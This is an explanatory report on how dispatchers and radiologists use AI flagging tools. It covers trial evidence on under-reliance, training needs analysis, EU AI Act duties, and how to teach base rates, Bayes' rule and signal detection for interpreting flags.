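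But a dispatcher who responds to a flag by questioning the caller also uses up time. The published accounts differ on what dispatchers were supposed to do. According to Blomberg and colleagues, they could ignore the flag or act on it by sending an ambulance and a physician's vehicle at once. According to Amann and colleagues, the protocol required them to ask again whether the patient was conscious and breathing, after which they could disregard the flag. A dispatcher who asked, heard that the patient was breathing and moved on would then have followed the protocol, even if the patient was really gasping. Juul Grabmayr, Dicker and colleagues (2024), in *Optimising telecommunicator recognition of out-of-hospital cardiac arrest*, reviewed 62 studies and found that gasping and other problems in judging breathing were the most frequently described obstacles to recognition. In some of the 22 unrecognised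 arrests, the dispatcher may therefore have ignored the flag, while in others the dispatcher may have checked it and got a misleading answer. The published counts do not separate these cases.

It is also unclear why dispatchers would have ignored flags. Amann and colleagues suggest that the dispatchers did not trust the tool, perhaps because it gave so many false alarms and never explained what had triggered a flag. This is plausible, but it comes from workshops with the people behind the tool and outside experts, not from interviews with the dispatchers.

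Dispatchers had little preparation for the tool. The lead researcher introduced it at four staff meetings, with an hour's training in each, and a one-month pilot followed so that most dispatchers would see at least one flag. Blomberg and colleagues wrote that, in hindsight, they should have provided more education, though the trial did not test whether that would have helped. The same dispatchers handled calls with visible flags and calls with hidden ones, so anything they learned from the visible flags could have improved their performance when flags were hidden, which would have made the tool look less useful than it was.

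### A later trial with a different result

Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment. Juul Grabmayr and colleagues found no other randomised trial on recognising cardiac arrest in emergency calls up to June 2024. Lee, Kim and Chang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, searched up to August 2026 and found only two randomised trials of AI in dispatch, including the Copenhagen one. They also describe two later evaluations of cardiac arrest software in live use. The software detected about 85% of arrests, roughly as well as before, but the evaluations do not show that dispatchers make any better use of it.

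The other trial did find that dispatchers followed the software. *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) studied two Swedish centres when several low-priority patients were waiting for one ambulance. The dispatcher pressed a button to compare the patients, and in about half of the cases the screen marked the one the software rated most at risk. Dispatchers sent the ambulance to that patient in 80.9% of cases when the screen showed the software's choice, and in 54.0% when it was hidden.

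The benefit to patients was smaller and less certain. The patient with the worst vital signs got the first ambulance in 68.3% of cases with the mark and 62.5% without it, a difference of borderline statistical significance. The researchers stopped the trial early, and Lee and colleagues judged it to have a high risk of bias. But the mark changed dispatchers' choices enough to show that they do not routinely ignore software.

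The Swedish tool differed from the Copenhagen one in several ways that could explain this. Dispatchers asked for its advice when they had to choose, so the advice did not interrupt them or arrive too late. They also had to pick somebody, so the tool could not raise a false alarm in the usual sense. It ranked patients who had already been triaged, which is a different task from recognising a dying patient during a call.

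Dispatchers under-relied on the tool. Spangler and colleagues estimated that following it every time would have raised the share of correct choices to 72.2%. Dispatchers were also poor at choosing when to overrule it. The screen showed whether the software's confidence was high or low, and high-confidence recommendations were right more often (78.5% against 67.4%), but dispatchers followed both kinds almost equally often (81.7% and 80.3%). Their willingness to follow the tool did not change significantly over nearly four years, so there was no clear sign of fatigue or growing trust.

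### Experts and contrary advice

Half of the teleradiologists (33 of 65) said they trusted the tool when it agreed with their own reading, but only two said they trusted it when it conflicted with their first impression. Neither of those two was among the 23 neuroradiologists, who specialise in the brain. Taken literally, these answers would mean the tool is nearly useless, since a flag can only change a report if it contradicts the reader.

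The radiologists' other answers suggest that the problem is less serious. About a third (23) agreed that the tool made them less likely to overlook a subtle bleed on a busy shift, which could hardly be true if they dismissed every flag they disagreed with. Someone can distrust a flag, look again because of it and find the bleed. Del Gaizo and colleagues asked about perceptions of one product in one network and did not observe decisions, so the two out of 65 measures attitude, not the rate of under-reliance.

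An experiment outside medicine shows more directly how confidence in one's own skill can lead people to reject correct advice. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, asked 47 trained tutors and 48 other people to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively, with advice from an AI system that was right 80% of the time. Without the advice, the two groups did about equally well. Over the whole experiment, tutors scored 71.2% and non-tutors 74.7%, because tutors more often overrode correct advice. Their independence also helped them when the AI was wrong. In those cases, when people saw only the AI's verdict with no explanation, tutors erred 66.0% of the time, compared with 75.5% for non-tutors.

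The tutors were mostly in their early twenties, and no one's health was at stake, so this is only an analogy for senior clinicians. Experience and skill usually go together, but the tutors had the experience that makes people trust their own judgement without being any better at this task. A senior doctor who is more accurate than the tool has much better grounds for overriding it.

### When rejecting the tool is right

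An operator who rejects a correct flag may still have made a reasonable decision given what they knew at the time. Blomberg and colleagues calculated that if dispatchers had obeyed every flag, including those hidden from them, they would have recognised 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens. That is about 28 ambulances for each extra arrest, and a 2.7% increase in such dispatches. Whether a service would accept this might depend on whether it has ambulances to spare or patients already waiting. The choice belongs to the service, which can also change the tool's threshold, rather than to a dispatcher in the middle of a call.

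Checking a flag takes much less effort than acting on it. A dispatcher can ask again about breathing in a few seconds, so ignoring a cardiac arrest flag without asking is hard to defend, even if only 18% of flags are right. Rejecting the flag is reasonable after the caller has clearly described normal breathing, and a course that taught dispatchers to override such answers could do harm.

How much the operator's own judgement adds also matters. In the digit experiment, students who had both the cues and the pictures did worse than if they had just followed the cues. Copenhagen's dispatchers had more to contribute. When they themselves suspected an arrest, they were right 55.8% of the time, about three times as often as the tool. Some teleradiologists commented that the tool mostly found obvious bleeds. If that is true, an experienced reader loses little by ignoring it, and a better tool would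 help the hospital more than a training course would.

### Signs of under-reliance

A low acceptance rate, like a high one, proves little by itself. Even a perfect dispatcher in Copenhagen would have rejected 82% of the flags. A supervisor learns more by comparing how often someone accepts correct flags with how often they accept false ones. The students in Dixon's study who used the false-alarm-prone aid agreed with 93% of its correct flags and 35% of its false ones, so although they were slow, they could still tell the two apart. An operator who rejects both kinds equally often is probably not examining them.

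Staff behaviour between the flag and the decision is easier to observe. A radiologist who takes a flag seriously returns to the marked part of the scan, and a dispatcher who does so asks about breathing again. Someone who closes the flag within a second or two has had no time to do either. A service that can hide the flags on some calls, as in Copenhagen, can also test whether showing them changes what dispatchers ask and when.

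Staff who rely too little on the tool when it flags nothing check repeatedly and run needless tests, and their other tasks suffer, as the students' steering did. A supervisor should be slow to discourage this checking, because it also catches what the tool misses.

Radiologists can record their first impression before they see the tool's output. If someone's final report never differs from that impression, even in cases where a contrary flag later proved correct, the tool is having no effect on their work. Complaints are also worth collecting. One teleradiologist wrote, "Please remove AI completely." A supervisor who hears a complaint like this should check the tool's false alarm rate before sending the person for training.

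The Copenhagen researchers learned which flags were correct by linking calls to the Danish Cardiac Arrest Registry. A call centre that does the same can judge its team as a whole, but not individual dispatchers. Each dispatcher received about seven correct flags in sixteen months, so one or two chance errors would greatly change an individual's score.

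## Working out what each operator needs to learn

When dispatchers ignore correct flags, a training needs analysis is a way to find out why before anyone designs a course. A course will help if the dispatchers lack some knowledge or skill, but not if the call script stops them from going back to a question or the flags come too late to matter.

### The procedure

1. Write down the decision that the flag should change. One sentence is enough if it names the operator, the moment and the options. "The tool supports cardiac arrest recognition" does not describe a decision, but "after a flag, the dispatcher decides whether to ask about breathing again" does. If accounts of that decision differ, as they do for the Copenhagen trial, nobody can say which dispatchers got it wrong.
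2. List the right action for a correct flag, a false alarm, a miss and a correct silence. The operator does not yet know whether the tool is right, so a correct flag and a false alarm need the same first check, and its result decides what comes next. A miss and a correct silence need the same routine search.
3. Watch what operators do now, on quiet shifts and busy ones, and in cases with no flag as well as flagged ones. Then ask them why they did it. Asking staff what training they would like is easier but less informative, because people who have stopped searching unmarked areas may not know that they have stopped.
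4. Compare what they do with the list, and find the cause of each gap.

| Cause of the gap | How to recognise it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | The operator cannot say what the tool detects or how often its flags are right | Teaching |
| Skill | The operator knows what to do but does it badly in a practice case | Practice with feedback |
| Authority | The operator could do it, but a rule, a script or a manager prevents it | A change to the rule |
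| Time | The operator does it well in practice, but even the best colleagues skip it on a busy shift | More staff or a different workflow |
| Tool quality | The flag is so late, unclear or often wrong that a careful operator gains nothing from it | A new threshold, a better tool or no tool |

An operator needs training only when the problem is a lack of knowledge or skill. Lack of skill and lack of time are the hardest causes to tell apart. A dispatcher who checks breathing well in a quiet room but not on a live call may have too little time, or too little practice at doing two things at once. Comparing colleagues on the same shift helps, because if some of them check breathing well on live calls, practice might help the rest.

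### A dispatcher and a radiologist

The table shows the second step for a dispatcher whose tool flags cardiac arrests and a radiologist whose tool marks fractures.

| Outcome | Dispatcher | Radiologist |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flag | Asks the caller to call out each breath, hears long gaps and starts resuscitation instructions | Looks again at the marked area, confirms the fracture and reports it |
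| False alarm | Asks the same thing, hears regular breathing and returns to the standard questions | Looks again at the marked area, finds no fracture and reports none |
| Miss | Asks about consciousness and breathing as on every call, and recognises the arrest without a flag | Searches the whole image and reports the unmarked fracture |
| Correct silence | Asks the same questions and carries on | Searches the whole image and reports it as normal |

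Suppose an ambulance service reviews 40 flagged calls. In 15 of them, the dispatcher had not recognised a cardiac arrest before the flag and did not check the patient's breathing properly after it. An analyst talks to the dispatchers and replays part of each call as an exercise. In three calls, the dispatcher thought the flag was a routine reminder, which is a gap in knowledge. In five, the dispatcher asked about breathing again but accepted "sort of" as an answer, which is a gap in skill. In four, the call software would not let the dispatcher reopen the breathing question. In two, the dispatcher was busy with a radio message from a crew, and in one, the flag appeared just as the call ended.

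Training could therefore have helped in at most eight of the 15 calls. Unlocking the breathing question might have helped in four more, and it would probably cost less than a course. It should also come before training, because staff have little reason to practise something their software prevents them from doing.

The 40 calls don't show what dispatchers do when the tool gives no alert. To find out, the analyst needs to identify confirmed arrests that the tool missed from ambulance records, then listen to those calls to check whether the dispatchers asked about breathing anyway.

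In the radiology department, the analyst might start with cases where the software flagged nothing. Suppose an audit finds ten fractures that both the software and the radiologist missed. Six were in ribs, and the manual shows that the manufacturer tested the software only on arms and legs. The radiologists had assumed it covered everything on the image. This is a gap in knowledge that a short briefing can close.

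The other four fractures were in wrists, which the software does cover. The radiologists find nearly all the fractures in a set of old wrist images when they read it without the software, but with the software on, they miss several unmarked fractures in a similar set. They read well unaided but search less thoroughly when the software is running. They therefore need practice with it on, including cases where it is wrong. More practice without it may not help.

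The analyst also learns that the department requires a written reason for rejecting a mark but not for accepting one. Accepting a doubtful mark is therefore less work than rejecting it, and a course on independent judgement would not change that.

### Eight competences

The details depend on the tool, but most operators are likely to need the competences below.

| Competence | What an assessor can observe |
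|---|---|
| Knowing what the tool detects and what its makers tested it on | Given a specific case, the operator can say whether the tool covers it |
| Interpreting a flag | The operator knows roughly what share of local flags are right, and makes the agreed check before acting on one or dismissing it |
| Searching independently | The operator finds a sign that the tool has missed, in a case with a known answer |
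| Resolving disagreement | The operator goes back to the evidence, asks a colleague if there is time, and otherwise follows the agreed default |
| Explaining a decision to a patient or caller | In a role play, the operator gives the reason in plain words and does not just cite the software |
| Recording an override | The record shows the operator's own judgement, the tool's output, the final decision and the reason |
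| Reporting a fault | After a staged fault, the right person receives a report with enough detail to find the case |
| Working during an outage | In a drill, the operator notices that the tool is off and does the task to the usual standard |

An outage is hard to notice if the display shows only flags, because the screen looks the same when the tool has crashed as when there is nothing to flag. A drill that begins by announcing the outage does not test whether operators would notice it.

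Operators can resolve a disagreement with the tool only if their employer has decided what they should do when they remain unsure. A radiologist can usually ask a colleague, but a dispatcher needs a default that takes effect within seconds, and choosing that default is a clinical decision for the service. Operators in the two jobs also need to give different explanations. A patient may want to know why a report disagrees with the software, while an emergency caller may only need to hear that the dispatcher has to ask about breathing again.

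Interviewees in Health Education England's *Cognitive biases and appropriate confidence in artificial intelligence (AI)-assisted clinical reasoning* suggested that clinicians record a first judgement, look at the tool's output, and then record whether their judgement has changed. Radiology departments already do something similar when they keep an on-call doctor's first report after a consultant adds to it. The interviewees wanted the recording to be as automatic as possible. Dispatchers would need that even more, because they have no time to type reasons during a call. The software could log the flag and its time, and the dispatcher could add a reason afterwards.

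An assessor will have to stage most of these situations. Where flags are as rare as they were in Copenhagen, someone watching a normal shift would probably see none.

### Comparison with published frameworks

The most detailed framework for recognition tools comes from Health Education England, a training body that is now part of NHS England. *Developing healthcare workers' confidence in AI* (Nix, Onisiforou and Painter, 2022) recommended three layers of training: a basic grounding in AI for all healthcare workers, advanced education for some, suited to their role, and training on each product for everyone who uses it.

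Health Education England's *Product-specific user training* lists 20 things the product training should cover. Many match the competences above, including the tool's intended use, its likely errors, what to do when it contradicts the clinician, how to record decisions and how to report errors. Sixteen are knowledge and four are skills. Three of the skills concern talking to patients, so the only skill of judgement is weighing the tool's prediction against other evidence. A course based directly on the list could therefore consist mostly of slides, with very little practice. However, Health Education England's *What happens next?* states that the requirements are not a detailed curriculum.

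The list omits two competences. The first is searching independently of the tool, although Health Education England's own page on cognitive biases warns that people may come to treat the absence of a flag as a sign of low risk. The closest item is familiarity with the consequences of false negatives, but a radiologist can know those consequences well and still search poorly. The second is working during an outage. Nix and colleagues make the staff who install and monitor tools responsible for a backup process, but do not include carrying it out among their advanced requirements for users.

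The NHS list is better on law and fairness. It covers who is liable when a wrong output harms a patient, and which features of a product may make it work less well for some groups. Both belong in a course. A clear answer about liability might also reassure people who worry about overriding their tool, as some of the teleradiologists do.

Nix and colleagues drew on a literature review and interviews, so their work shows what experienced people think users need, but not which training improves decisions. The interviewees they name include hospital doctors, regulators and AI companies, but nobody from an ambulance service. Their work is therefore a better guide for radiologists than for dispatchers, and they did not write it for commercial call handlers.

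The University of Manchester analysed the learning needs of health staff for Health Education England's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Digital Healthcare Technologies Capability framework*. The framework's six areas include human factors, data management and AI, according to HTN's *Health Education England publishes AI and digital capability framework* (2023). It can help an employer plan general education, but it covers too much to define a course on one tool. Misra, Keane and Hogg (2024) separate foundation training for all clinicians, which they think would take a few hours, from product training for most of them. They warn that the foundation training may vary between professions and regions if many educators deliver it.

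### Supervisors, trainers and buyers

Nix and colleagues divide the workforce by what people do with AI rather than by profession or seniority. They call those who set national policy Shapers, those who lead and buy locally Drivers, those who build tools Creators, those who install and monitor them Embedders, and those who work with them Users. One person can have several roles. Supervisors of front-line staff have no category of their own, and educators are included among the Shapers.

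Supervisors need the same competences as front-line staff, and must also be able to read the tool's logs. They need to understand why a high agreement rate proves little and why seven correct flags are too few to judge one dispatcher. They should also be able to sort performance gaps by cause, because they are the most likely to blame an operator for a problem caused by the script. An assessor can test these skills by giving them logs and recordings and asking what they would change.

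Trainers need examples of the tool's real errors and the share of its flags that prove correct at their site. Health Education England reported that, at the time of its research, most users relied on suppliers for product training and no standards governed its content. It also said that small suppliers may lack the resources to teach large numbers of staff, and recommended that suppliers and local teams build the training together. The supplier knows the software best but has a commercial reason to present it well, so the local team should probably choose the error cases.

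Buyers make decisions that later training cannot reverse. Health Education England's *Appendix A* gives them a long list of questions, including how the developer validated the tool, whether the training data suit local patients, whether the hospital should run its own validation, and who is liable for errors. A buyer could add questions about training, such as whether the supplier will provide cases that the tool got wrong, a practice version, and notice before an update changes how the tool behaves.

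Health Education England marks advanced education on cognitive biases as not applicable to Drivers or Shapers. That seems wrong for anyone who chooses a display or designs a course. A buyer who does not know how people come to over-rely on a tool may choose one whose display encourages over-reliance.

### Duties under European law

The European Union's AI Act places duties on providers, which develop AI systems or sell them under their own name, and on deployers, the organisations that use them. For a recognition tool, the deployer is usually the hospital or call centre. Three of the Act's articles matter for training, and recent amendments changed the wording of one and the dates of the other two. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), the amendments took effect on 27 July 2026.

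Article 4, on AI literacy, has applied since 2 February 2025 to all AI systems, including those that are not high-risk. It used to require providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had enough AI literacy. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) now requires them to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", taking account of people's experience, their training and the setting. They need not guarantee any particular level for any individual. The legislators explained that a strict duty did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller ones. An employer could now probably comply by running a modest general course, but this would not show that a dispatcher can handle a flag. The Dutch data protection authority has published a more organised approach with four steps, which SAIG lists as identify, set objectives, implement and evaluate.

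Articles 14 and 26 apply only to high-risk systems, and the amendments did not change their wording. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's online edition, requires providers to supply a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it and stay aware of automation bias. Awareness is a weak safeguard, since some students in the life-support simulation followed a wrong diagnosis despite a warning. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the law's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias.

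Employers have the more direct duty. *Article 26*, as published by the European Commission, requires them to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". This list is close to the causes in the needs analysis, and an employer cannot comply by training people who have no power to override the tool. The article does not mention time, though support could reasonably include it. Employers must also monitor the system, report serious incidents, keep its logs for at least six months and tell workers before introducing it. For many high-risk systems, including those for emergency calls, they must also inform the people affected by the decisions. The article does not prescribe how, and few services would want a dispatcher to do this during a call about a patient who may not be breathing.

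These duties start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include evaluating emergency calls. They start on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, and this group is likely to include most diagnostic imaging software. If a tool was in use before the relevant date, the duties apply only once its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A public ambulance service that installed a tool in 2026 and never significantly changed its design could therefore have until August 2030.

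### How the law treats emergency-call tools

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) include an example much like the Copenhagen tool. The software transcribes the call, compares it with earlier calls and checks for signs of a life-threatening emergency. The Commission classes it as high-risk because it helps to classify the call. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems* explains that this is so even if the decision is left to the dispatcher. If the tool also counts as a medical device, it may come under the rules for products instead, so a service should ask its supplier which date applies.

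Software that transcribes unclear calls and picks out relevant keywords is not high-risk in the draft, because it does not evaluate or classify the call. In practice, though, if the screen highlights "not breathing", a dispatcher may well treat it as a flag, and may treat the lack of a highlight as reassurance. A service should base its training on how dispatchers use the software, whatever its legal classification.

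The European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk AI also affect trainers. Under the draft, an AI simulator that lets emergency staff practise is not high-risk as an emergency-call system. But if AI scores the trainees and the scores influence whether they are promoted or keep their jobs, the Commission would class that AI as a high-risk employment system. The EU AI Act also restricts software that infers workers' emotions. The guidelines are not binding, and EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026) reports that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026.

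### Guidance in the UK and the United States

British hospitals and ambulance services may soon have new rules. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare published its recommendations on 10 September 2026, according to the government's press release, *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026). They include continuous monitoring of tools in use and public access to safety information, which would give trainers better evidence about errors. Pathology in Practice's *Report sets out blueprint to accelerate safe AI adoption in UK healthcare* notes that the government has yet to respond formally. In *RCR welcomes expert commission's blueprint for healthcare AI regulation*, the Royal College of Radiologists promises to support doctors' training in AI. Until firmer rules arrive, a British employer could reasonably start with the NHS list of 20 items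 and add independent search and outages.

AHRQ, the US federal agency for research on healthcare quality, describes clinicians as moving from making decisions to reviewing AI output. It warns that this arrangement depends on people reviewing effectively and consistently, which they don't always do. This description is not a training standard, so an American employer still has to work out which competences its own tool requires.

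## Teaching what a flag and its absence mean

A dispatcher who hears that a tool detects 85% of cardiac arrests may conclude that a flag has an 85% chance of being right. In Copenhagen the true figure was about 18%. Medical students and qualified staff often make the same mistake with screening tests, according to Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Natural frequency tree- versus conditional probability formula-based training*. They confuse the share of ill people who test positive with the share of positive tests that are right. The simplest way to correct this is to use counts instead of percentages, for example by explaining that about 18 of every 100 flags in Copenhagen were right.

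### Counting the calls

A trainer can start with all the calls the Copenhagen tool processed and split them first by whether there was a cardiac arrest and then by whether the tool flagged the call.

1. Of 169,049 calls, 1,110 were cardiac arrests and 167,939 were not.
2. The tool's sensitivity was 85.0%, so it flagged about 944 of the arrests and missed 166.
3. Its specificity was 97.4%, so it flagged 2.6% of the other calls, or about 4,366, and stayed silent on 163,573.
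4. That makes 5,310 flags, of which 944 were right. This is 18%, or about two in eleven.
5. It also makes 163,739 calls without a flag, of which 166 were arrests. This is roughly 1 in 1,000.

The trial's own log has 5,847 flags, so these counts are close enough for teaching but not for an audit. With 151 other calls for every arrest, even a small error rate produces many false alarms.

Trainees who learn that 82% of flags are false may decide to ignore them, so the next step is to compare flagged calls with calls picked at random. Of 5,310 random calls, about 35 would have been arrests. The 5,310 flagged calls included 944, 27 times as many. A flag is usually wrong, but it still raises the chance of an arrest from about 1 in 150 to more than 1 in 6.

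The absence of a flag needs the same care. The tool missed 15% of the arrests, even though 99.9% of the calls it didn't flag were not arrests. Arrests are so rare that, without the tool, a dispatcher could already say that any call was 99.3% likely not to be one.

A missing flag can also mean that the tool did not process the call. In Blomberg and colleagues' trial, the servers were too small, so the tool processed only three-quarters of the 226,130 calls. If cardiac arrests were equally common in the other 57,081 calls, those calls included about 375 arrests. Counting these, about 1 in 400 calls without a flag was an arrest. Adding the calls whose flags the trial deliberately hid would raise that proportion.

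### Adding the operator's own evidence

The 18% applies to someone who knows only that the tool flagged the call, but a dispatcher has also been listening to the caller. Bayes' rule is the correct way to combine the flag with what the dispatcher has heard, and it is easiest to use with odds. The odds of an arrest are the chance of an arrest divided by the chance of no arrest, so a 20% chance is odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25.

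Odds after the flag = odds before the flag × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio of a flag is the share of cardiac arrests that the tool flags divided by the share of other calls that it flags. In Copenhagen that was 85.0% divided by 2.6%, or about 33. The likelihood ratio for the absence of a flag was 15.0% divided by 97.4%, or about 0.15, so an unflagged call has less than a sixth of the odds of being an arrest that it had before the tool was used.

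Suppose a dispatcher thinks there is a 20% chance of an arrest before the flag appears. The flag raises her odds from 0.25 to about 8.2, a probability of 89%. Counts give the same answer. Of 100 such calls, 20 are arrests and the tool flags 17 of them. It also flags 2 of the other 80, so 17 of the 19 flags are correct.

The 89% figure is correct only if the tool's errors are independent of the dispatcher's own evidence. The tool would still have to flag only 2.6% of the non-arrests among the calls that make her suspicious. That is unlikely, because her suspicion and the tool's score are based on the same words. If a caller says that her father has collapsed and "isn't breathing right", the sentence worries the dispatcher and raises the tool's score, even if he has only fainted. Suppose that 20 of 100 such calls are arrests, and that the tool flags 19 of them and 20 of the other 80 calls.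 A flag is then right in 19 cases out of 39, so the dispatcher should put the probability of an arrest at 49%, not 89%.

The Copenhagen results are weak evidence of this overlap. With the flag hidden, dispatchers recognised 90.5% of the arrests that the tool had detected, against 77.5% of all arrests. If their errors were independent of the tool's, the two figures should be about the same. The comparison is rough, however, because the first figure excludes some kinds of call.

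Trainees can allow for this without the algebra by asking themselves whether the tool could have picked up the thing that worries them. The Copenhagen tool looked for patterns in the words, so a gasp in the background is more independent of the flag than anything the caller had already said. The answer to a new question about breathing is better still, because the caller gives it after the flag has appeared.

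### How radiologists combine the two

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) measured how well professionals do this. The latest version of their study, from August 2026, covers 227 radiologists who read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients. Sometimes they also saw the patient's clinical history, an AI system's estimate of the probability of each condition, or both. They gave their own probability on a slider and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. Accuracy here means agreement with the average opinion of five chest specialists.

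The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw its estimates, they moved their answers towards them, but on average became no more accurate. Their accuracy improved when the AI's estimate was close to zero and fell when it was in the uncertain middle range.

Agarwal and colleagues traced this to two errors. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight. In the odds formula, a perfect reasoner gives a weight of 1 to each source, but the model that best fitted the radiologists' answers gave 0.88 to their own judgement and 0.26 to the AI. These weights work as powers, so a likelihood ratio of 33 would multiply the odds by only about 2.5. With the same weights, the dispatcher who started at 20% would reach about 42%. (No dispatchers took part, so this only illustrates the size of the error.)

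The radiologists also treated the AI's estimate as separate evidence, although it came from the X-ray they had just read. This error can explain why some answers got worse. Giving the estimate too little weight cannot, because moving too little in the right direction still improves an answer. Suppose a condition affects 10% of patients, and a faint shadow leads a radiologist to put the chance at 50%. If the AI's estimate is 30%, she should usually lower her own, because the AI's estimate already takes the shadow into account and is still lower than hers. If she treats it as separate evidence, it looks like a reason to raise hers, because 30% is well above 10%. In 22.5% of assessments, ignoring the overlap pointed in the opposite direction from the correct calculation, and in those cases seeing the AI's estimate made the radiologists less accurate.

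The radiologists had seen 50 example X-rays with the AI's output, read that the AI used only the X-ray, and passed a comprehension test. Knowing where the AI's evidence came from was evidently not enough to make them allow for it. But nobody had taught them how to do that, so a course that did might work better. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless someone can correct these errors, most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who does not see its output.

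### When acting is worthwhile

Even a perfect probability is not enough for an operator to decide what to do. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* explains that doctors may treat malaria when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly, but want near certainty before they give chemotherapy for a suspicious lung lesion.

The point at which acting becomes worthwhile follows from two quantities. The benefit is how much better off things are if the operator acts and the condition is present. The cost is how much worse off they are if the operator acts and it is absent. If p is the probability that the condition is present, acting is worthwhile when

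p × benefit > (1 − p) × cost

which rearranges to

p > cost / (cost + benefit)

The right-hand side is the action threshold, a probability that depends on the consequences, unlike the tool's threshold, which is a score that somebody sets in the software. According to *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*, Pauker and Kassirer brought the idea into medicine in 1975, and it also suits decisions such as referring a patient. *The threshold model revisited* sets out their model with a value for each of four outcomes: treated or untreated, with or without the disease. *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* gives the same formula as 1 / (1 + benefit/cost), so only the ratio of benefit to cost matters.

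Sending an ambulance needlessly ties up a crew for a while, but sending one to a patient who needs it may save a life, and most of that benefit is lost within minutes. If a service thinks the benefit is 50 times the harm of a needless dispatch, its threshold for sending an ambulance is about a 2% chance that the patient needs one. A flag with an 18% chance of being right is well above that threshold.

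However, the 18% figure overstates how likely a flag is to be right once a dispatcher has judged the call. Many false alarms in Copenhagen were on calls that got the full emergency response anyway. Following every flag would have sent about 28 needless ambulances for each extra arrest recognised, so only about 3% of the flags that would have changed the response were right. That is still above the 2% threshold, and more than enough to justify asking again about breathing.

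A biopsy of a lung nodule can collapse the lung, and the benefit of acting at once is smaller because a repeat scan in a few weeks is often a reasonable alternative. If a doctor thinks that benefit is four times the harm, the action threshold is 20%, and an 18% chance falls just short. A breast biopsy is safer, so its threshold should be lower. The follow-up decisions in Agarwal's experiment implied that radiologists typically considered a needless follow-up half as bad as a missed diagnosis, which gives a threshold of one in three.

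Operators should not have to do this calculation during a shift. The service can do it once and teach them the result as a rule, such as "after every flag, check the breathing again unless the caller has clearly described normal breathing."

### Telling cases apart and saying yes

Suppose two trainees practise on the same set of flags.

| Trainee | Correct flags accepted | False alarms accepted |
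|---|---|---|
| Anna | 90% | 60% |
| Ben | 60% | 20% |

The two are about equally good at telling correct flags from false ones, but Anna says yes more often. A trainer who looked only at correct flags would therefore think her much better.

Signal detection theory separates these two things. It assumes that every case gives a person some amount of evidence. There is more on average when the condition is present, but the two groups of cases overlap. The person says yes when the evidence passes a personal cut-off, called the criterion. The ability to tell the groups apart is d′ (pronounced "d prime"), the distance between their averages in standard deviations:

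d′ = z(share of real cases accepted) − z(share of other cases accepted)

Here z turns a share into a position on a bell curve. Anna's d′ is 1.0 and Ben's is 1.1. Psychologists often call d′ "sensitivity", which can be confusing because a tool's sensitivity is a different measure.

Changing a person's criterion and raising their d′ call for different teaching. Telling Ben to trust the tool more would shift his criterion. Like Anna, he would then accept more correct flags but also more false alarms. To raise his d′, he has to get better at judging the evidence, for instance by learning what gasping sounds like over the phone.

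The Copenhagen tool had higher sensitivity than the dispatchers (85.0% against 77.5%) but lower specificity (97.4% against 99.6%). These figures give a d′, which measures how well each told arrests from other calls, of about 3.0 for the tool and 3.4 for the dispatchers. In an earlier test on recordings from 2014, reported in *Machine learning as a supportive tool to recognize cardiac arrest* (Blomberg, Folke and colleagues, 2019), both had a d′ of about 2.9. The ranking is uncertain because these values assume bell curves of equal width and dispatchers in the later study saw some of the flags. Still, the tool may have caught more arrests mainly because its threshold for flagging was lower, not because it was better at telling arrests from other calls.

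Suppliers often describe a tool by its AUC, the area under a curve that covers every possible threshold. A tool that guesses scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. Like d′, the AUC measures how well the tool tells cases from non-cases, but it does not show how many flags will be right at the threshold in use.

### When old lessons become wrong

The figure of 18% of flags being right applies to one tool with one threshold and one mix of calls. The table shows what happens if either the mix or the threshold changes. The second column of figures shows the results if the same tool were used on a health advice line where only 1 call in 5,000 is an arrest. The third shows the results if the supplier raised the threshold, reducing sensitivity to 70% and increasing specificity to 99.5%.

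| | Copenhagen | Rarer arrests | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls | 169,049 | 169,049 | 169,049 |
| Arrests | 1,110 | 34 | 1,110 |
| Correct flags | 944 | 29 | 777 |
| False alarms | 4,366 | 4,394 | 840 |
| Share of flags that are right | 18% | 0.7% | 48% |
| Chance of an arrest when there is no flag | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 33,000 | 1 in 500 |

A dispatcher who moved to the advice line with her old expectations would take flags far too seriously. If she stayed in dispatch and the tool's threshold were raised, she would take flags too lightly, even though about half of them would now be correct. She would also trust the absence of a flag too much, because the tool would miss twice as many arrests as before.

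The share of flags that are correct can change slightly even when the software stays the same. The tool was almost equally accurate on the 2014 recordings and in the later trial, but arrests fell from 0.85% of calls to 0.66%, and the share of correct flags fell from 20.9% to 17.8%.

Pighin, Ghin and Tentori (2026) point out in *Repeated exposure rivals lightweight training in Bayesian inference* that when a condition is more common, a flag is more trustworthy and the absence of one is less so. They add that specificity has more influence on how far a flag can be trusted, and sensitivity on how far its absence can be. Trainers should therefore date any figures they teach and recalculate them from local records after a software update or when the service takes on a new type of call. Sensitivity and specificity may have changed too, since a tool can perform differently on patients unlike those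 its makers tested it on.

### Does teaching with counts work, and does it last?

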